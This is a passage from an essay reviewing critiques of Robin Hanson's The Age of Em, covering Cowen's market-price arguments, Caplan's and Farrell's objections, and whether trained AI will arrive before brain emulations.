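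New goods are a further complication. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) includes the objection that "economic growth" is not really one thing. People save less if they expect to have plenty of what they already buy, but they may save more if they expect something new and wonderful to go on sale. For example, anyone who hoped to afford a scan in 2060 to make an em of themselves would have a strong reason to start saving now.

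### Cowen's challenge to AI pessimists

Cowen has kept using the market argument, but his later posts are mostly about how people who think AI may kill everyone invest their own money. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he answered the common reply that nobody can profit from the apocalypse. He argued that things would get visibly worse first, and anyone who had bet on falling markets could collect then. People who insist that the end will come as a complete surprise are predicting that no evidence over the next twenty years will persuade a single extra investor. Cowen asked why, in that case, they should be so sure already.

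He made the advice specific in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), where he said worriers should spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on out-of-the-money puts, cheap contracts that pay off only if share prices fall a long way. Few do, and Cowen suspects deep down they don't expect things to be that bad. He gives no credit for owning shares that would gain from AI, because such shares earn a normal return even if the owner's theory is wrong. When readers objected that nobody would start to worry until AI systems were already in control, he pointed out in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026) that the objectors were already worried.

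The newsletter Slow Boring published a reply by a writer who had asked such people for investment advice. Most of the advice was optimistic about markets, such as "buy Nvidia", and had paid off well. These people expect AI to become very powerful before it becomes dangerous, so they bet on the boom. Cowen is right that a boom and a later crash call for different bets, and that someone who expects both could make both. But a person may not buy puts because he expects the boom to last for years or dislikes paying for insurance, so the lack of puts is weak evidence about what he believes.

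Puts would be the wrong bet for someone who agreed with Hanson, because in his scenario people who own capital get rich. The bet that fits his scenario is against long-term bonds, and as the example of the short seller showed, it loses money for as long as nothing happens. Cowen's posts on AI also suggest that prices would be more informative later, because he expects them to adjust as evidence builds up, and emulation would produce plenty of evidence before it reached humans. A working emulation of a mouse, which the surveyed neuroscientists expected decades before a human one, would show investors that the method works in mammals. If long-term interest rates and the share prices of emulation companies didn't move then, Hanson would find that much harder to explain than market prices in 2016.

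## Social science as a way to forecast, and AI as a rival to emulation

Even if ems came, Hanson's account of their cities, working hours and friendships might be wrong. Critics other than Cowen attacked that part of the book, and the growth of AI since 2016 has raised a separate doubt.

### From people to ems

Hanson's method depends on ems having human minds. An em would remember a human life and think as a human does, so he expects findings about people to hold for ems. He works out what circumstances ems would live in, looks up how people behave in similar ones, and assumes ems would do the same.

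Hanson's forecast of very large cities is an example. Businesses gain from being near one another, but crowding and slow travel limit how big a city can get. Ems could avoid most travel by meeting in virtual reality, but they would still want to be close together, because a fast em would notice a delay when talking to someone across town. Light takes a tenth of a millisecond to cover thirty kilometres, which an em running at a thousand times human speed would experience as a tenth of a second. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson called this "very standard urban econ". Bryan Caplan, his colleague at George Mason, described the result on Econlib as "hard social science fiction". Writers of hard science fiction try to respect the laws of physics, and Hanson also tries to respect what social scientists know.

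Social science would be much less useful for forecasting trained AI, which is software that learns its abilities from data. Hanson told Horgan that programmers can write desires into a program explicitly, whereas ems inherit theirs. Research on how people choose friends or cope with long hours applies to ems because ems are copies of people. Nobody knows how much of it would apply to a machine that isn't a copy of a person.

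Much of Hanson's forecast depends on his assumption that ems come first. If trained AI could do every job first, and for less than an em costs to run, employers would have no use for ems. Wages might still collapse and the economy might still grow very fast, since a company can copy trained AI as easily as it could copy an em. But the workers wouldn't have human minds, and most of *The Age of Em* is about how workers with human minds would live.

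### Cowen's questions in 2018

Cowen questioned Hanson about *The Age of Em* in Conversations with Tyler (2018), an episode of his podcast recorded on 6 February in front of economics students. They talked mainly about *The Elephant in the Brain*, Hanson's new book with Kevin Simler about hidden motives. Hanson said that signalling, or behaviour that serves to show one's abilities or loyalties, explains "well over 90 percent" of what people do in a rich society.

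Cowen opened the discussion of ems with Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations, and asked whether the aliens had all uploaded themselves. Hanson said no. Ems would experience virtual reality, but they would run on real computers that need energy and buildings. Their economy would grow much faster than ours and so become visible from far away sooner, unless it destroyed itself. A commenter on the Overcoming Bias post *Caplan on Age of Em* estimated that an economy doubling every month could surround the sun with solar cells in about two years. Ems therefore make the paradox harder to explain. Hanson's best guess is that life hardly ever gets started, though he told the audience not to "rest easy" on that.

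Cowen next asked whether uploading is a kind of signalling, or whether people who upload are going against their instinct to signal. Hanson answered that he could analyse the em world without knowing why anyone joins it. If some people upload, he argued, an economist can work out what happens next.

Cowen then found a possible conflict between Hanson's two books. If ems eventually account for 99.9 percent of everything ever produced, he said, then whatever makes people upload would explain nearly all of history, and signalling couldn't explain 90 percent of everything. Hanson replied that one could say the same today. He said signalling explains much of what rich people do with the resources that came from humans' power over other animals, but not why humans became so much more powerful.

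Hanson's reply works because the two percentages measure different things. A man who spends nine-tenths of an inherited fortune on impressing his neighbours may still owe the fortune itself to his grandfather's luck. Hanson had also limited his figure to rich societies, whereas most ems would live at subsistence. When Caplan asked from the audience how much would be left if only conscious signalling counted, Hanson said probably 30 percent or less.

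Cowen's question does raise a problem that Hanson didn't address, which is that people's reasons for uploading affect who uploads. If the first scans destroy the brain, the volunteers may be mostly dying, devout or reckless, and an employer who wants willing workers can copy only them. Hanson can ignore their motives when he predicts wages, which depend on the number of copies, but not so easily when he predicts how religious ems will be.

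Finally, Cowen asked how far Hanson would identify with his own upload. Hanson said he didn't know. Cowen objected that he had thought about it more than anyone else, and Hanson answered that some questions stay open even after long thought. He believed at the time that he would identify with it, but conceded that he might change his mind after chatting with it for a while. He was more confident that, out of 7 billion people, some would identify with their uploads enough to create them, and that the age of em would follow. His scenario requires only a few hundred such people, or about one in twenty million, although they also have to be extremely good at their jobs.

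In his questions, Cowen took the em scenario for granted and looked for contradictions in it, which fits his advice to read the book for something other than prediction. He did not ask how likely ems are or bring up neuroscientists or market prices.

### Caplan's robot-like workers

Caplan thinks Hanson's whole analysis depends on which people employers copy. He pointed out on Econlib that Hanson keeps drawing analogies from ordinary humans to ems while saying that employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. He asked why employers wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, whom he described as humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. If they did, he argued, most of Hanson's detail would be roughly the opposite of the truth. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It, he called it silly to talk about ems' love lives and religiosity.

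Caplan also expected ems to be slaves. In a later post on Econlib (2016), he wrote that most people would feel little sympathy for them, and that whoever made the copies would control both the choice of brains and the conditions the copies woke up in. Punishing slaves for missing an impossible quota hurts their owner. But an owner with a thousand copies of one worker knows what that worker can do, so threats become more effective. In his reply to Hanson, Caplan gave the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared for their lives and built a bomb quickly.

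Hanson answered that workers have always varied, and that historians still learn about past workers by comparing them with people today. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, and nobody concludes that they had no personal lives. Ems might be somewhat more submissive than modern workers without being a different kind of creature. The most productive people he knew were not at all like robots, and in the research he had read, threats of pain seemed useful only for routine physical work. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, he added that the first scans would kill the person scanned. People who saw ems as human and expected them to be slaves would not volunteer, so scanning them would mean killing them against their will.

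Hanson and Caplan tried to settle the matter by scoring the book's accuracy. In Overcoming Bias' *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson asked how accurate it was compared with simple, standard academic theories. Caplan answered that if employers copied robot-like people and enslaved them, at least 90 percent of the details would be wrong. He put Hanson at the 20th percentile of academics for accuracy, but at the 99th or higher for the number of forecasts. Hanson then challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan did so in Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions* and lowered his estimate of the share that was wrong to 80 percent.

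Hanson counted again, starting with the 23 passages Caplan had commented on. He left out four, because Caplan had misread two, quibbled over a word in another and said he couldn't judge the last. Caplan disagreed with 12 of the other 19, or 63 percent. Six of those disagreements came from his belief that ems would be robot-like, so without it he would have rejected only six of the 19, or just under a third.

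Five pages are a small sample, and neither scorer was neutral, but the count suggests that both men overstated their case. Hanson had thought that the docility of ems mattered little to most of the book, while Caplan had thought that it ruined nearly everything. Caplan's verdict depended on it for almost a third of the passages.

Caplan is right that research on motivating skilled workers comes mostly from people who are free to quit, so Hanson can't use it to rule out an economy of coerced ems. But Caplan's argument requires ems to be more than docile. By Hanson's account of the test, Caplan claimed that they would never disagree with one another, never need excuses and have no personality "in a human sense". A humble workaholic still quarrels with colleagues and grieves for a parent, and so would a copy of one. Caplan cited no research showing otherwise.

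Caplan was harshest about the forecast that the economy would double every month, which he called Hanson's "single craziest claim". In support of the forecast, Hanson cites 3D printers that can make about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, such a printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks. He also notes that growth sped up enormously when farming replaced foraging and again when industry replaced farming, and that another jump of the same size would give a doubling time of between a week and a month.

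Neither argument is strong. A printer can't make its own electronics, which require a chip factory, and nobody has shown that a chip factory can reproduce itself in a month. Two past jumps are also very little data. Caplan added that zoning laws and shortages of land or materials would slow growth long before it reached monthly doubling. Hanson replied that people could have said the same before farming or industry, and that his book is about what happens once somebody overcomes the obstacles. Caplan answered that monthly doubling means overcoming new obstacles faster and faster. He thought that even if ems arrived, one in a million was a generous estimate of the chance of monthly doubling.

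Yet in the same reply Caplan said he could believe in a 1 percent chance that ems would emerge within a century, which just meets Hanson's own standard for a scenario that deserves a book. But unlike Cowen, Caplan mostly argued that Hanson's analysis would fail even if ems came.

### Farrell and the limits of prediction

In Washington Monthly, Henry Farrell, a political scientist at George Washington University, quoted Cowen's verdict and wrote "I agree". He then gave his own reasons and didn't mention neuroscientists or bond prices.

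Farrell doubted that social scientists can predict the future in any detail. He thought Hanson had combined an evolutionary view of society with the belief that competition quickly finds the most efficient arrangement everywhere. Real businesses do come to resemble each other to some extent, he wrote, but politics and people's preference for others like themselves may explain this as well as efficiency does. Competition may lead to new arrangements, but slowly and in unexpected ways. Following the philosopher Ernest Gellner, Farrell argued that social scientists should identify the forces that limit the range of possible futures rather than make specific predictions.

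If Farrell is right, *The Age of Em* does much the same thing as good science fiction, which also follows a change through to its social consequences. He meant this partly as praise, because it was why he found the book valuable. He compared it with the novels of Hannu Rajaniemi, who imagines a solar system full of emulated minds that the powerful reshape and break. Farrell thought Hanson put markets first and hierarchy second, and never quite decided whether ems were free workers or slaves.

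In Overcoming Bias' *Henry Farrell on Age of Em*, Hanson replied by comparing weather and climate. Nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next year, but scientists can say how more carbon dioxide will change the average. He claimed to be forecasting a social climate. He had described one specific future, but he meant it as the middle of a wide range, and he suspected that Farrell had mistaken the detail for confidence. He also pointed out that Farrell's hunch about more hierarchy and fewer markets is a forecast about the overall pattern too. He added that much of the book holds whether or not ems are slaves.

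Hanson's last objection to Farrell is good, because nobody can say that Rajaniemi's future seems more plausible without some idea of which futures are likely. The comparison with climate is less convincing. Climate scientists can test their models against physics and a long record of past temperatures. Hanson has the whole of human history to draw on, but it includes only two earlier changes on the scale he has in mind, and nobody could copy a worker during either of them. His method is probably better for predicting the direction of a change than its size. Wages would surely fall if anyone could copy skilled workers cheaply, but predicting that the economy would double in a month requires much more evidence.

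Hanson's general answer to such critics, on Overcoming Bias, was that many of them criticise social science but accept guesses about the future from physicists and computer scientists. One reader there expected economics to describe even extraterrestrials, but didn't trust Hanson's claims about how ems would socialise or what they would value. This distinction is sensible, because scarcity would constrain any worker, whereas customs depend on the worker's kind of mind.

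### Trained AI instead of ems

Cowen did not suggest that AI might make ems unnecessary, either in his June 2016 post or in his 2018 questions about the book. That possibility would have been a stronger reason for his "no" than the three he gave. Hanson and his readers did discuss it. In a line that a reader quoted on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that there were "far more reasons to doubt" that anyone would learn to "hand-code software as broadly smart as humans" than to doubt ems.

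The reader objected to the word "hand-code", citing a DeepMind system that could play about fifty Atari games. In older systems, programmers had to tell the software what to look for, such as whether an object was about to hit the player. DeepMind's programmers wrote a learning method, and the system learned the games by playing them, given only the pixels on the screen and the score. Another reader replied that people still write part of every such system. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection to Hanson's argument, because a short program that learns is far easier to write than a long one that contains everything a person knows.

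A commenter on Hanson's first reply to Cowen, also on Overcoming Bias, compared the cost of training a neural network with that of scanning an expert's brain as ways for a company to get useful expertise into a computer. Companies were already training networks and making money from them, whereas scanning needed a whole new technology, so he expected scanning to "lose the race".

So far he has been right. By late 2026 trained AI often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, while no emulation has reproduced one learned memory from a particular animal. Trained AI can also do some of forecasters' work. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reported that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. He listed conditional forecasts, the kind Hanson makes in his book, among the things researchers still need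 to test.

Trained AI can't yet do every job that a person can, and ems could still arrive before it can. But on the timetable that the typical neuroscientist gave in the 2024 survey, AI would have to stall for about a century for that to happen. AI might also speed up brain scanning, and people might still want ems in the hope of living forever. Ems could then exist without an age of em, since they would have to compete for work with machines that were already cheaper.

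Hanson's argument about growth doesn't depend on human minds, and some economists now make a similar argument about AI. According to *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026), Anton Korinek, a University of Virginia economist who leads research at the AI company Anthropic, warns that fully automating AI research could set off explosive growth within three years.

Hanson has been sceptical that AI is an urgent danger. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said it was probably too early to put much effort into reducing the risk from advanced AI. Later, on a podcast that the writer Richard Hanania introduced in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, he put the chance that a sudden leap in AI would end the world at less than 1 percent. Both conversations took place before the AI systems of 2026 existed, so they don't show what he thinks now. They are also about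 catastrophe, and someone can think AI is fairly safe and still expect it to arrive before ems.

Cowen rejected ems without doubting thinking machines in general, and he expects trained AI to change a great deal, including his own profession. In March 2026 he published the monograph *The Marginal Revolution: Rise and Decline, and the Pending AI Revolution*. According to New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026), the monograph's last chapter explains why marginalism, the habit of analysing choices by their small gains and losses, will dwindle, and Cowen laments that economists' intuitions no longer seem to work.

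Cowen is calmer about jobs. He and his co-blogger Alex Tabarrok argued on The a16z Show's *Tyler Cowen & Alex Tabarrok on AI, Jobs, and Economic Growth* (June 2026) that economic growth matters most, and that earlier technologies created new industries even as they destroyed old jobs. His earlier book *Average Is Over*, according to Tyler Cowen's website, tried to predict whose skills would complement smart machines and who would struggle. That question makes sense as long as machines and people are good at different things, which would no longer be true if a trained AI could do every job.
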